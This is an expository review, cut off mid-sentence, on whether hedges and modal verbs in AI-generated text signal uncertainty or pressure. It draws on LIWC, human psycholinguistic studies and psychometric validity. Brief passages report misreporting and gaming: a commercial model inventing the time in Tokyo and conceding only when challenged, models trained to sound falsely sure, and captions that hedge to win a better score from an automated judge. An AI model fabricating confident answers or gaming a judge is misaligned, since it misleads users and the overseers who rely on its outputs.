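# Hedging and Modal Verbs as Psychological Markers in AI-Generated Text

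## Hedges, modal verbs and what it means for a marker to transfer

People use hedges and modal verbs, among other words, to signal how sure they are and how much choice they are leaving someone else. "Perhaps" and "I think" soften a claim, while "must" and "have to" press for an action. Since the 1960s, psychologists have used computers to analyse people's wording as indirect evidence about the people themselves. Since the 1990s they have often used a program named Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which calculates the share of a text's words that fall into categories such as certainty or anger. Researchers now run the same kind of count on text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), for instance, applies LIWC categories to the reasoning that models wrote out while classifying classroom talk.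 Psychologists built those categories to study people, and a model may hedge for different reasons than a person does. A reader may still respond to the hedge, so how a word affects readers is a separate question from what it reveals about the model.

A marker is a word or phrase that researchers count as a sign of something they cannot observe directly, such as uncertainty. A hedge weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, and a booster ("clearly", "definitely") strengthens it. Both contribute to epistemic stance, which is the certainty a writer expresses about a claim and the grounds given for it. Modal verbs can hedge, boost or do neither. Linguists call a modal epistemic when it concerns possibility or likelihood ("it might rain") and deontic when it concerns obligation or permission ("you must leave", "you may leave").

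### Counting by hand and by program

Suppose an overworked employee asks a chatbot whether to speak up, and the chatbot gives this reply, an invented one of exactly 50 words:

> Your manager may not know how much extra work you do, so you should tell her this week. You could bring a short list of examples. The talk should take ten minutes. She will probably listen, and you clearly have a case. You do not have to apologise for asking.

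The reply has three hedges when its words are read in context. "May" leaves open what the manager knows, "probably" softens a prediction, and "should" in "should take ten minutes" expresses an expectation, where "will" would have made a flat prediction. "May" and this "should" are also epistemic modals. "Clearly" is the only booster. The "should" in "you should tell her" is deontic, and so is "have to", although the "do not" before it removes an obligation. "Could" offers an option. This is close to permission, but few readers would think the chatbot was giving permission to bring a list, so the tally excludes it.

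| Marker | Expressions | Count | Per 100 words | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "may", "should" (take), "probably" | 3 | 6 | 600 |
| Epistemic modals (also hedges) | "may", "should" (take) | 2 | 4 | 400 |
| Boosters | "clearly" | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Deontic modals | "should" (tell), "have to" | 2 | 4 | 400 |

Each rate is the count divided by 50, then multiplied by 100 or 10,000. LIWC's percentages are rates per 100 words, so 50 hits in a 1,000-word speech make 5.0%. A larger base is handier for rarer words, and *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of obligation words in human and AI text, uses 10,000. In a 50-word reply, one more "should" would add 200 to the rate per 10,000, so LIWC's *How It Works* advises some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words.

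The program LIWC counts words without interpreting them. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, give the example of a novel that opens "It was a dark and stormy night". LIWC looks up "it", finds the word under function words, pronouns and impersonal pronouns, adds one to each total, and moves on to "was". For the less obvious categories, panels of three judges had decided beforehand which words belonged, and two votes were enough to include or remove a word. The judges did not vote separately on the many uses a word can have.

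Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) fully document one scheme for counting hedges and boosters in AI text. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, they had four models judge everyday disputes from a Reddit forum and explain their verdicts. Their word list contains twelve hedges and seven boosters. Word boundaries keep "may" from matching inside "maybe". An asterisk is a wildcard, so "seem\*" matches "seems" and "seemed", but "appear\*" also matches "appearance". Matching ignores capitals, so the month of May counts as a hedge. A negation window cancels a match when "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it, which keeps "not clearly" from counting as confidence. The window can also cancel a real hedge, such as "may" in "I do not know: she may refuse".

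Their score, net stance, is boosters minus hedges per 100 words. In the reply to the employee, the program would find one booster and three hedges ("may", "probably" and "could"), a score of −4. The hand count is also −4, but only because two of the program's mistakes cancel out. It counts an offered option as doubt, and it misses "should take ten minutes" because "should" isn't on its list. Hart and colleagues' list of positive deontic modals (must, ought to, need to, has to, have to, had to, should) gives three hits, or 600 per 10,000 words. Only one of the three, "you should tell her", is a request to the employee.

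### One form, several jobs

According to Hunter and Grant's *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective for the analysis of large online datasets?*, part of LIWC's appeal is that it is supposed to analyse form and function at the same time. Modal verbs make this hard because one form can have several functions. "May" expresses possibility in "she may be late" and permission in "you may go". "Could" expresses possibility ("it could fail"), suggestion ("you could call her") and past ability ("she could swim at four"). "Should" gives advice, states an expectation, or means "if", as in "should you need help". Wolfsdorf (2021) shows a similar difference for "must" by contrasting "He must be caught in traffic" with "He must be caught and punished". The meaning of "may not" also varies. In von Fintel's (2006) encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language*, "He may not have any cake" refuses permission,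 while "He may not be home" leaves a possibility open.

The standard linguistic explanation of this flexibility comes from the semanticist Angelika Kratzer. On her account, a modal has little meaning of its own. "Must" and "have to" convey that something holds in all the best possibilities, while "may" and "can" convey that it holds in at least one of them. Context determines which facts to hold fixed and what makes one possibility better than another. In *Priority modality*, Kaufmann (2026) ranks one possible world as at least as good as another if it satisfies every ideal that the other satisfies. The ideals may come from a body of law, someone's goals or someone's wishes. For an epistemic reading, the ranking depends on what is plausible or typical. *How many meanings for 'may'?* takes the opposing view that "may" and "can" have several related meanings stored in the language. The dispute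 makes no difference to a plain word list, which matches only spelling and so cannot distinguish these readings on either theory.

Even a researcher reading closely can misread a modal verb. Hart and colleagues illustrate human writing dense in obligation with phrases from a short story about a mother and daughter, including "must be a witch", which reads far more easily as a guess than as a duty. They do warn that one form can serve different functions, and they count modal forms without assigning each one a deontic meaning.

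LIWC's developers argue that occasional miscounts matter little in a long text. The program files "mad" under anger, and so miscounts "he's mad for her", but a happy writer will use plenty of other happy words and few other angry ones. This argument holds for random errors, but when a writer's usage skews the count in the same direction every time, more text only makes the wrong figure more precise. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found an example in about 15 million words of model explanations. "Reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" looked like candidate hedges, and each appeared between 0.16 and 0.43 times per 100 words. None of the 200 occurrences checked by hand was a true hedge, and two thirds were plain assertions such as "your reaction is reasonable". Including these words would have added tens of thousands of false hedges to the count.

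A category's name is no more reliable a guide to what it measures than the words in it. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared human facilitators with Llama, Meta's language model, on a combined "hedge and empathy" list, and the humans scored higher. Their turns contained 116 hedges and 3 empathy words, while Llama's contained 94 and 30. The study interprets the result as hedging, but a reader who took the score as a measure of empathy would credit the humans with more of it, even though Llama used ten times as many empathy words.

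### Two senses of autonomy

Psychologists also use modal verbs as markers of autonomy, a term that covers two ideas. The first is the speaker's own sense of acting freely. "I want to finish this" presents the work as chosen, while "I have to finish this" presents it as forced. The second is the freedom a speaker leaves the listener. "You could finish this today" is easy to decline, but "you must finish this today" is not. Communication that leaves the listener a real choice and respects their reasons is called autonomy support, and wording that presses for compliance is called controlling language. A program that counts "have to" without checking the pronoun before it mixes the speaker's own sense of obligation with pressure on the listener.

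With a chatbot, the two senses also need different evidence. Nobody can tell from the sentence "I have to decline" whether anything in the model resembles a feeling of compulsion, but researchers can ask users whether "you must" makes them feel cornered.

To a listener, the modals do differ in force. "You ought to call your mother, but of course you don't have to" makes sense, but it stops making sense if "ought to" and "have to" are swapped. *Modality and Language* adds that a speaker can say "I should go to confession, but I'm not going to", but that the sentence sounds wrong with "must". Modals can also imply different kinds of authority. Hart and colleagues contrast a parent's "you have to" with a notice of what "patrons must" do.

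But a forceful verb does not always put pressure on the listener. "You have to take the subway", one of Kaufmann's examples, tells a traveller how to get where they already want to go, and "You should have a cookie" is an invitation. Wolfsdorf's "You must see the new Eakins exhibition" uses the strongest verb of all to make a warm recommendation. Counting controlling words would penalize all three speakers, so a high count in AI advice is at most a reason to read the advice.

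### How a model comes by its manner of writing

Two stages of training shape how a model uses these words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. GPT-3's collection consisted of scraped web pages, digitised books and Wikipedia. Published descriptions of the training data for Llama and Gemini are similar, though developers disclose little about most later models. Hart and colleagues argue that such a mixture leans towards formal, edited prose, and that a model learns to use modal verbs as that kind of prose does. Post-training then shapes how the model answers users, through example answers and rewards for responses that human raters or scoring programs prefer. This can spread a cautious or friendly tone to answers that don't call for it.

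Researchers have not settled how much pretraining and post-training each contribute to models' use of modals. Hart and colleagues found a similar shortage of obligation words in eleven separately developed models and see the shared training text as an important cause. They compare this with work by Tantucci and Culpeper, who attribute ChatGPT's restraint in quarrels to deliberate post-training. The similarity among the eleven models can't settle the question, because developers working independently may still reward the same measured tone. Under either explanation, a model can write "perhaps" because similar answers usually contain the word. People also hedge out of habit, but researchers have checked some human hedges against other signs of doubt.

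### What transfer requires

A marker transfers if it supports the same inference in AI text that researchers have shown it supports in human text. This definition combines four claims.

1. Function: the word does the same job in the sentence, so that "could" expresses doubt in AI text as often as it does in human text.
2. Source: the word reflects the same kind of state in whatever produced it, so that more hedges go with less confidence.
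3. Effect: readers respond to the word as they would if a person had written it.
4. Comparability: a given score means the same amount of doubt, or of pressure, for a model as for a person.

One of these claims can hold when another fails. In "the train may be late", the word "may" expresses a possibility whoever wrote it, so the claim about function holds. But if the model writes "may" just as often when it has good grounds as when it is guessing, the claim about source fails. Either way, a traveller who reads the sentence may leave home ten minutes early.

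Testing any of these claims requires a criterion, an independent measure to check the marker against. The 200 hand-checked words served as a criterion for function. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had something closer to a criterion for source, because three of their models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded each reasoning trace for strong verification, meaning a serious re-examination that could have changed the verdict. QwQ-32B hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but showed strong verification least often, in 14% of its traces, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and human coders agreed only moderately with Gemini about which verification was strong, but the result is a reason not to assume that tentative wording reflects actual reconsideration.

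A confound is something that varies along with a marker and could explain its apparent meaning. Suppose a model hedges all its medical answers to the same degree and also makes most of its mistakes in medicine. Its hedges will seem to predict error, although within medicine they do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can control for topic through study design, as Hart and colleagues did in part of their study by pairing each human text with a model's answer to the same prompt. Pairing does not control for formality, which is the explanation they favour.

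The claim about comparability depends on measurement invariance, the condition that an instrument measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Without it, a marker can still rank doubt correctly within each group, but its values can't be compared across groups. Suppose people write 1 hedge per 100 words when they are certain and 3 when they have no idea, while a model writes 4 and 6. The count follows doubt perfectly within each group, but comparing the counts across groups would make the model at its most confident look less sure than a person who has no idea.

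## What the markers were shown to mean in people

An inference from a marker can carry over to AI-generated text only if it holds in people. For hedges, the most direct test is to ask people questions, record how they word each answer, and compare the wording with how sure they feel.

### Hedges and doubt

In 1993 Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark had students answer general-knowledge questions aloud and then rate how strongly they felt they knew each answer. The weaker the feeling, the longer the students had taken to reply, and the more often they had hedged with a phrase such as "I guess" or let their voice rise as if asking a question. Smith and Clark thought the students did this partly to save face, because a wrong answer is less embarrassing after a warning. In 1995 Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams played recorded answers to other people, who used pauses and intonation to judge whether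 the speaker knew the answer.

The same students answered easy and hard questions, so a habit of saying "I guess" could not have produced the pattern. But these were short spoken answers to questions with a right answer, and the evidence from longer accounts is weaker. Tausczik and Pennebaker describe a 2007 study in which Pasupathi asked people to recount an event from their lives. Those who chose an event they had already told someone about used fewer tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps", "guess") than those who chose one they had kept to themselves. Tausczik and Pennebaker suggest that people have not yet formed an untold event into a story. That may be right, but the events people keep to themselves also differ from the ones they share, and embarrassment about an event could make someone hedge too.

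Rank could also explain hedging, since the same review describes the language of lower-status people as more tentative. A junior officer who tells a captain "maybe we should check the fuel" may be unsure about the fuel, or may be quite sure but wary of the captain.

### What a word count can measure

Panels of judges voted words in and out of each LIWC category, and a second set of three judges then repeated the exercise, with agreement of 93% to 100%. This establishes that English speakers regard "perhaps" as a tentative word. Testing whether a person who writes it often is in doubt requires an independent measure of doubt.

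Psychologists usually check a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. They look for at least .60 or .70, but word categories often score far lower. Across about 2,800 varied texts, Tausczik and Pennebaker report an alpha of .14 for "a", "an" and "the", even though these words clearly belong together. This is partly because questionnaires repeat similar questions, while a writer who has just used "perhaps" has less need of "maybe". LIWC's 2015 manual lists alphas of .44 for the tentative category and .31 for certainty. Correcting for the low and uneven frequency of single words raises these to .83 and .73.

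A category with a low alpha can still be useful, but two texts can get the same score on it with quite different words. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* warns that a few words often contribute most of a category's total. The manual for the 2022 version lists "if", "or", "any" and "something" as the most frequent words in the tentativeness category, so a recipe that calls for butter or oil, and more salt if needed, scores as tentative. None of these four words weakens a claim the way "perhaps" does.

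Hunter and Grant make the critics' case by checking LIWC's classifications by hand in 15 categories, using 2,771 words written by eight users of a white nationalist forum. For anger, precision (the share of the program's hits that were correct) was perfect, but recall (the share of relevant words it found) was only 41.7%, or 10 of 24 words. For auxiliary verbs, which include the modals, precision was only 49.6%, or 139 of 280 hits.

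That second figure is weaker evidence against counting modals than it seems. In all but one of the errors, the program had mistaken a main verb for an auxiliary, as it would with "have" in "they have a car". This mistake would rarely arise with "must" and "might", which are hardly ever main verbs. The program did well on the broad cognition category, which includes the tentative and certainty words, with a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 88.5%. But Hunter and Grant were checking whether each word had to do with thinking, and a writer can use such a word without being in any doubt.

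Critics also object that nearly all evaluations of LIWC have come from its developers and advocates, and that many LIWC studies justify the link between words and psychology by citing other LIWC studies. LIWC's defenders reply that errors cancel out in long texts. Chung and Pennebaker also hold that words carry psychological information independently of their context. If so, a category could be useful even when many of its matches are wrong, as long as the totals predict something about the writer.

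*The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people to see how LIWC categories relate to five broad personality traits. The table shows how three of these categories relate to self-rated traits, with the results corrected for the unreliability of the personality questionnaires. "Discrepancy" is LIWC's name for words such as "should", "would" and "could", which contrast how things are with how they might be.

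| LIWC category | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | .01 | −.06 | −.07 | −.04 | −.03 |
| Certainty | .03 | .01 | .02 | .04 | −.01 |
| Discrepancy | −.03 | −.03 | −.03 | −.01 | −.07 |

A correlation of −.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the differences between people. The strongest correlations for each trait were between .08 and .14, and all 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the variance on average. In a sample of tens of thousands of people, correlations this small can be statistically significant but useless for judging any one writer. They aren't evidence against reading hedges as signs of passing doubt, because a personality questionnaire doesn't measure how sure someone was of a particular sentence.

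The correlations were larger when other people rated personality than when people rated themselves. Using more tentative words correlated with openness to experience at .16 in observers' ratings and .01 in self-ratings. The observer estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from .05 to .28.

### Putting numbers on "likely"

Some hedges express a degree of probability, and since the 1960s researchers have been asking people what number they have in mind. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018. They averaged the numbers for each of the 35 phrases that had at least four sets of results. The averages rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. Nobody can answer below 0% or above 100%, so any stray answer pulls the averages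 for "impossible" and "definite" towards the middle.

Readers vary a good deal around these averages. The average for "perhaps" has a standard error of 3.57 points, which puts its 95% interval at roughly 43% to 57%. That interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and an individual reader can be well outside it. For "likely", an earlier study that Vogel and colleagues cite found readings from 50% to 95%. A doctor who means 60% can say "likely" to a patient who hears 90% without either of them noticing. According to Vogel and colleagues, most people don't realise how differently others interpret these words.

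Mandeep Dhami and Thomas Wallsten argued in 2005 that each person has a stable vocabulary of probability phrases, and that the order in which two people rank the phrases is a better basis for comparing them than the numbers they assign. A comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian samples supports this, since the three groups put 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. Readers therefore reliably rank "very likely" above "possible", but they differ on how far apart the two are.

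What a phrase means to people also depends on the setting. For 29 of the 35 phrases, results differed between studies by more than chance. Vogel and colleagues had combined medical, gambling and banking studies with others that gave no context, so some of this spread probably comes from context. Their participants were mostly students, with only one sample of patients. Official tables that assign a range of numbers to each phrase are one remedy, but people often ignore them. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) therefore compared four ways of presenting the ranges that US intelligence agencies use, in an experiment with 924 participants.

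The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen has argued since the 1980s that hedging phrases convey more than a probability. In an experiment he ran with Wibecke Brun, people read that there was "some possibility" that a treatment would help, or that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. The two phrases suggested similar probabilities, but far more people recommended the treatment after reading the first. "Some possibility" directs attention to success and "quite uncertain" to failure, so even an accurate conversion of both to 30% would lose the difference that affected the decision.

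### Hedging out of tact

In 2006 Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop a medical condition, which was insomnia for some and deafness for others. People were more likely to take "possibly" as tact when the condition was deafness, and those who took it as tact thought deafness more probable than did those who took it as doubt.

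The standard account of such tact comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published their theory of politeness in 1978 and revised it in 1987. They start from two wants that they attribute to everyone. People want others to approve of them, which Brown and Levinson call positive face, and they want to act without interference, which they call negative face. A request, a criticism or a piece of advice can threaten either. The weight of the threat is a sum:

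W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in their culture. As W rises, the speaker should choose a more careful strategy. Hedging is one of the main ways to protect the hearer's negative face.

Someone who wants comments on a draft may tell a close colleague "read this for me" but ask the head of department "I was wondering if you could perhaps have a look". The writer is equally sure of wanting comments in both cases. In Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, the second request has more hedges because the head is more socially distant and has more power over the writer. A hedge in a request or in advice is then a sign of respect for the other person's freedom, which is nearer to autonomy support than to doubt. Critics have questioned whether social distance, power and the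 size of the imposition can simply be added together, as the theory proposes. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that the theory's emphasis on freedom from interference fits Japanese politeness badly.

The long dispute over women's speech shows how hard it is to tell why people speak tentatively from how often they do it. Robin Lakoff proposed in 1973 that women speak more tentatively than men because they hold a subordinate position in society. Leaper and Robnett (2011), in *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, pooled 29 observational studies with 3,502 participants. Women used more tentative language by 0.23 standard deviations, but the difference fell to 0.15 when they removed the most extreme tenth of the results. For hedges alone, the difference was also 0.15. At that size, the two distributions overlap by more than 85%, so knowing how much a person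 hedges barely helps predict their gender.

If subordination were the cause, the gap should be widest when women talk with men. Leaper and Robnett found no reliable difference between mixed and single-gender conversations, although only five samples were single-gender. The gap was larger among undergraduates (0.31) than among other adults (0.10), but every undergraduate study took place in a laboratory, so the effects of age and setting can't be separated. Leaper and Robnett conclude that women's tentative language reflects sensitivity to other people more than a lack of assertiveness. Their comparison of groups and pairs fits this conclusion poorly. They had predicted that sensitivity would produce a larger gap in pairs, and a lack of assertiveness a larger gap in groups. The gap was 0.43 in groups and 0.18 in pairs, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .08).

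Their definition of tentative language follows Lakoff in including intensifiers such as "so" and "very", on the theory that they soften an assertion. Other researchers count "very" as a booster. Intensifiers showed the largest gender difference, at 0.38, so researchers who classed them as signs of confidence could have drawn a different conclusion from the same conversations.

How tentatively people write also depends on the topic. In the UC Davis study *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, Nicholas Palomares asked men and women to write emails and found no gender difference in tentativeness on neutral subjects such as recommending a restaurant. People became more tentative when a topic made them think about gender and was associated with the other gender. A count of hedges from one topic is therefore a poor measure of how someone talks in general.

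People may also hedge while disagreeing, to show that they are still listening. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, trained an algorithm to recognise language that expresses willingness to engage with opposing views, which includes hedges. Minson and Chen, in a review quoted by The Journalist's Resource, list "perhaps" and "sometimes" alongside acknowledgements such as "I understand that". According to advice from Northwestern University based on the same review, receptive speakers also limit negation and explanatory words such as "because". A person can follow this advice without becoming less certain of their own view.

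Yeomans and colleagues then tried the algorithm on government executives discussing contentious policies. Its scores agreed with how receptive the executives' partners found them, but not with how receptive the executives thought themselves. Partners also rated the more receptive executives as better teammates and advisers. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them, though those editors may have differed from others in other ways. An experiment gave stronger evidence of cause, because writers who followed a "recipe" based on the algorithm came across as more persuasive and more desirable partners for future work.

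Hedging was only one part of that recipe, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of "perhaps". The same limitation applies to a later model, described in a 2022 abstract of the same title. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues pooled arguments on controversial topics from 2,860 online workers for that model, and the features selected for it include acknowledgement and subjectivity.

### "Must" against "could"

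Research on autonomy has an advantage over most research on hedges, because experimenters usually write the messages and randomly assign people to them. Much of it belongs to self-determination theory, in which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people work more willingly and with better results when they feel they are acting by choice. The rest comes mainly from reactance theory, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. It holds that when people feel someone is threatening their freedom, they are motivated to restore it, for instance by doing the opposite of what they were told or by dismissing the speaker.

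In a 1994 experiment, Deci and colleagues gave students a dull computer task and varied whether the instructions gave a reason for doing it, whether they admitted it might be boring, and whether they stressed choice or applied pressure with words such as "should" and "must". The experimenters then left the students alone to see whether they would continue unasked. Students who had received two or three of the supportive elements (the reason, the admission and the emphasis on choice) spent longer on the task than those who had received one or none. This supports the theory, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of modal verbs, since a student could receive two supportive elements and still hear "must".

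In 2004, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues ran three field experiments with about 800 students. Some students read instructions with phrases such as "you can" and "if you choose", while others read "you should" and "you have to". The first group processed the material more deeply, did better on tests and persisted longer. The instructions also gave different goals for learning, but the experiments tested every combination of goal and wording, so each effect could be estimated separately. However, "if you choose" explicitly offers a choice, so "you can" alone might have had a smaller effect.

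Reactance researchers have tended to change much more at once. In a widely used design from 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen wrote forceful and mild versions of messages about flossing and drinking. The forceful drinking message told students that they had to be part of the solution, called the evidence crystal clear, declared that any reasonable person must agree, and ended with a blunt command. Students who felt their freedom threatened reacted with anger and critical thoughts, which were associated with less favourable attitudes to the advice. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supported this view of reactance as a combination of anger and counter-argument. But the forceful messages combined boosters, obligation words, commands and a hint of insult, so no analysis of the results can separate their effects.

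In 2007, Claude Miller and colleagues compared health messages that used "should", "ought", "must" and "need to" with softer versions. The controlling wording made readers feel more threatened and think worse of the message. The softer versions relied partly on words such as "perhaps" and "maybe", so they had more hedging as well as less obligation. Some messages also had a short postscript telling readers that the decision was theirs, which reduced the sense of threat.

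The simplest test of wording adds a phrase to an ordinary request. In 2000 Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual reported that 10% of people in a French shopping street gave money for a bus fare when asked plainly, and 47.5% did when the request ended "but you are free to accept or to refuse". Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that the phrase increases compliance in most settings, though less when people can put off the decision. The size of the original effect should be treated with caution, because Guéguen also contributed many of the later studies, and a journal has since retracted another of his field experiments.

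In 2008, Erika Patall and colleagues combined 41 studies that gave people an actual choice instead of just talking about one, and found that having a choice raised motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations. If real options have an effect of that size, replacing one "should" with "could" in a long answer is unlikely to have a larger one. None of these experiments changed only a single modal verb in a message.

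### The inferences that held

The best-supported inference about speakers is that when they answer factual questions, they hedge more on the answers they are less sure of. The evidence comes from comparing answers by the same person, with a separate confidence rating for each. No comparable evidence supports using hedge counts to measure personality, or to measure doubt when people give advice or disagree, because they may also hedge to be tactful.

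The evidence about audiences is broader. People largely agree on how to rank probability phrases, but not on what probability each one conveys. They resent messages that combine commands with words of obligation, and respond well to disagreement that includes hedges and acknowledgements. Based on the human research, it is reasonable to expect "must" to feel more pressing than "could", but there is no dependable estimate of how much difference the modal verb makes by itself.

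## Reasons to expect transfer or its failure

The students in Smith and Clark's experiment hedged more when they felt less sure of an answer. Language models learned to write from text written by people with the same habit, which is the main reason to expect a model's hedges to carry information. The main objection is that a model can pick up the habit without the feeling that produced it in people.

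### Learning from other people's doubt

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write a model's prediction of the next word as a probability that depends on the text so far:

P(x_t | x_<t) = f(x_<t; θ)

where x_t is the next word or piece of a word, x_<t is everything before it, and θ stands for the values that training adjusts. Suppose people write "perhaps" more often about the causes of the First World War than about the year it began. A model that predicts their text well has to make "perhaps" more probable in an answer about the causes. Nobody needs to teach it what doubt is.

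This argument assumes that hedges accompany doubt in the training text, which is only partly true. The best human evidence comes from short spoken answers, while models learn largely from written prose, in which people also hedge out of tact or convention. The argument also assumes, less plausibly, that a model is unsure about the same things as the people who wrote the text. Biographers state birth dates without hedging because they have looked them up. A model that has retained nothing about a minor footballer has still learned that biographies state birth dates this way.

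*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a commercial model that, when asked for the time in Tokyo, answered 3:47 PM. The model had no clock, but acknowledged this only when the user objected. DeVilling attributes the answer to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer. But pretraining could produce the same mistake, since people who write down the time have usually just checked it.

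### Wording without the process

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies a stricter test to psychological measures of AI, taken from a 2004 paper by Denny Borsboom and colleagues. They argued that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. In people, a weak feeling of knowing plausibly leads to "I guess", but a model might produce the same words through learned associations alone, a failure Lin calls mechanistic substitution.

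Lin's main example is anxiety, which in people presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, but doubt requires less. A model may give one answer six times out of ten and other answers the rest of the time, which is a kind of uncertainty whether or not the model feels anything. Training on word prediction does not rule out a causal link between that uncertainty and the model's hedges, because the training goal does not determine what happens inside the trained model.

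Still, a model's uncertainty may not show in its wording. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches the model's accuracy. But if every reply begins "The answer is", readers can't tell how confident the model is.

Post-training can weaken the link further. DeVilling argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound sure. The argument rests on selected examples and other people's studies, but *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) documents a training method that acts on hedges directly. It trains models to caption images, and it multiplies a caption's reward R by a penalty:

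R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here n_amb is the number of ambiguous expressions, including "perhaps", "seems" and "might be", and n_free is an allowance that grows with the caption's length. One hedge over the allowance cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. The penalty is meant to deter captions that hedge systematically to get a better score from the automated judge. But the allowance depends on length, not on how blurred the picture is, so a caption with good reason to hedge throughout receives the same penalty.

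Developers can also train models to express uncertainty faithfully. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), a model edits answers whose sentences carry confidence tags. It is given a list of markers for each range of confidence and told to improve the style without changing how sure each sentence sounds. Hedges may therefore be informative even though post-training shapes them, but a result for one model may not hold for another, or for the next version of the same one.

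These accounts make different predictions, and questions on which people are sure but the model is ignorant separate them best.

| Main source of a model's hedges | When hedges should increase | An obscure birth date that reference books state flatly |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own uncertainty | When the model is likely to be wrong, even within one topic | The model hedges |
| Doubt in the training text | When people disagree or do not know | The model gives a date without hedging |
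| A manner learned in post-training | When the setting is one where training rewarded caution | The model hedges as much as it would on a famous birth date |

All three sources could contribute to the same answer. A correlation between hedges and errors across mixed topics would be consistent with any of them, because questions that puzzle people are often hard for models too, and developers may encourage caution in those areas.

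### Five sources of validity evidence

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has an established way of handling such disputes. Its main rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US organisations for education and psychology (AERA, APA and NCME) have published jointly since 1966. Under this approach, researchers gather evidence for a particular interpretation of an instrument's scores, not for the instrument itself, and they need new evidence for a new kind of respondent. Lin applies the rulebook's five sources of evidence to language models, and each sets a requirement for a hedge count.

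Evidence from content concerns whether the list covers the ways a writer can express doubt and contains little else. In DeVilling's Tokyo example, the model invented a time, then took it back in 30 words, agreeing that the user was "absolutely right" and admitting that it had no access to real-time data. Under Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's word list, the retraction has no hedges and one booster, "absolutely", for a net stance of about +3.3. The invented time has no markers and scores 0, so the retraction is scored as the more confident of the two.

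Response processes are the steps that lead from the attribute to the score. For a hedge count, the most direct evidence about these steps would come from changing a model's confidence, for instance by altering its internal activity, and checking whether its hedging changes too. Agreement with human coders cannot replace this evidence. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (2026) discusses a system that judged whether students had constructed original arguments about a text. That judgement requires comparing their arguments with the text, yet the system became less accurate when it was also given the text. Its prompt included instructions to look for certain vocabulary, and codes based on vocabulary can match human codes without measuring originality.

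Evidence from internal structure concerns whether the items relate to each other as the theory predicts. Word categories have low Cronbach's alphas in human text. Researchers would have to recompute alpha on AI text, as *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020) did for its categories using each word's share of 17,583 texts. But a high alpha would be ambiguous, since "perhaps", "may" and "likely" could rise together because the model is uncertain or because it has a cautious house style.

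The most familiar kind of evidence is how a measure relates to other variables. Hedges should increase with errors and with low sampled confidence, and should not merely reflect topic, style or length. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) uses a checklist for text measures that includes whether researchers have shown a measure to be distinct from these three. It finds no such test in a well-known collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion. The test is essential for hedges because long and formal answers offer more opportunities to hedge.

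Finally, a harmful consequence of using a score counts against an interpretation of that score only if it comes from a fault in the measure. For example, if a company ranked chatbots for humility by counting hedges, a fault in the measure would let developers raise their chatbots' rankings by adding "perhaps" to correct answers.

Lin also proposes "computational analogs" of psychological attributes, which would keep an attribute's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. The suggested analog of anxiety includes an increase in uncertainty markers. The same count of these markers could then serve as evidence of doubt in one study and of something like anxiety in another, and researchers would need other evidence to distinguish the two.

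### What happened to human questionnaires

Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly with questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 instruments for personality and risk-taking, some of them behavioural tasks. Many questionnaires mix forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", with reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second. A respondent who favours high numbers whatever the item says might answer 4 to both. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as

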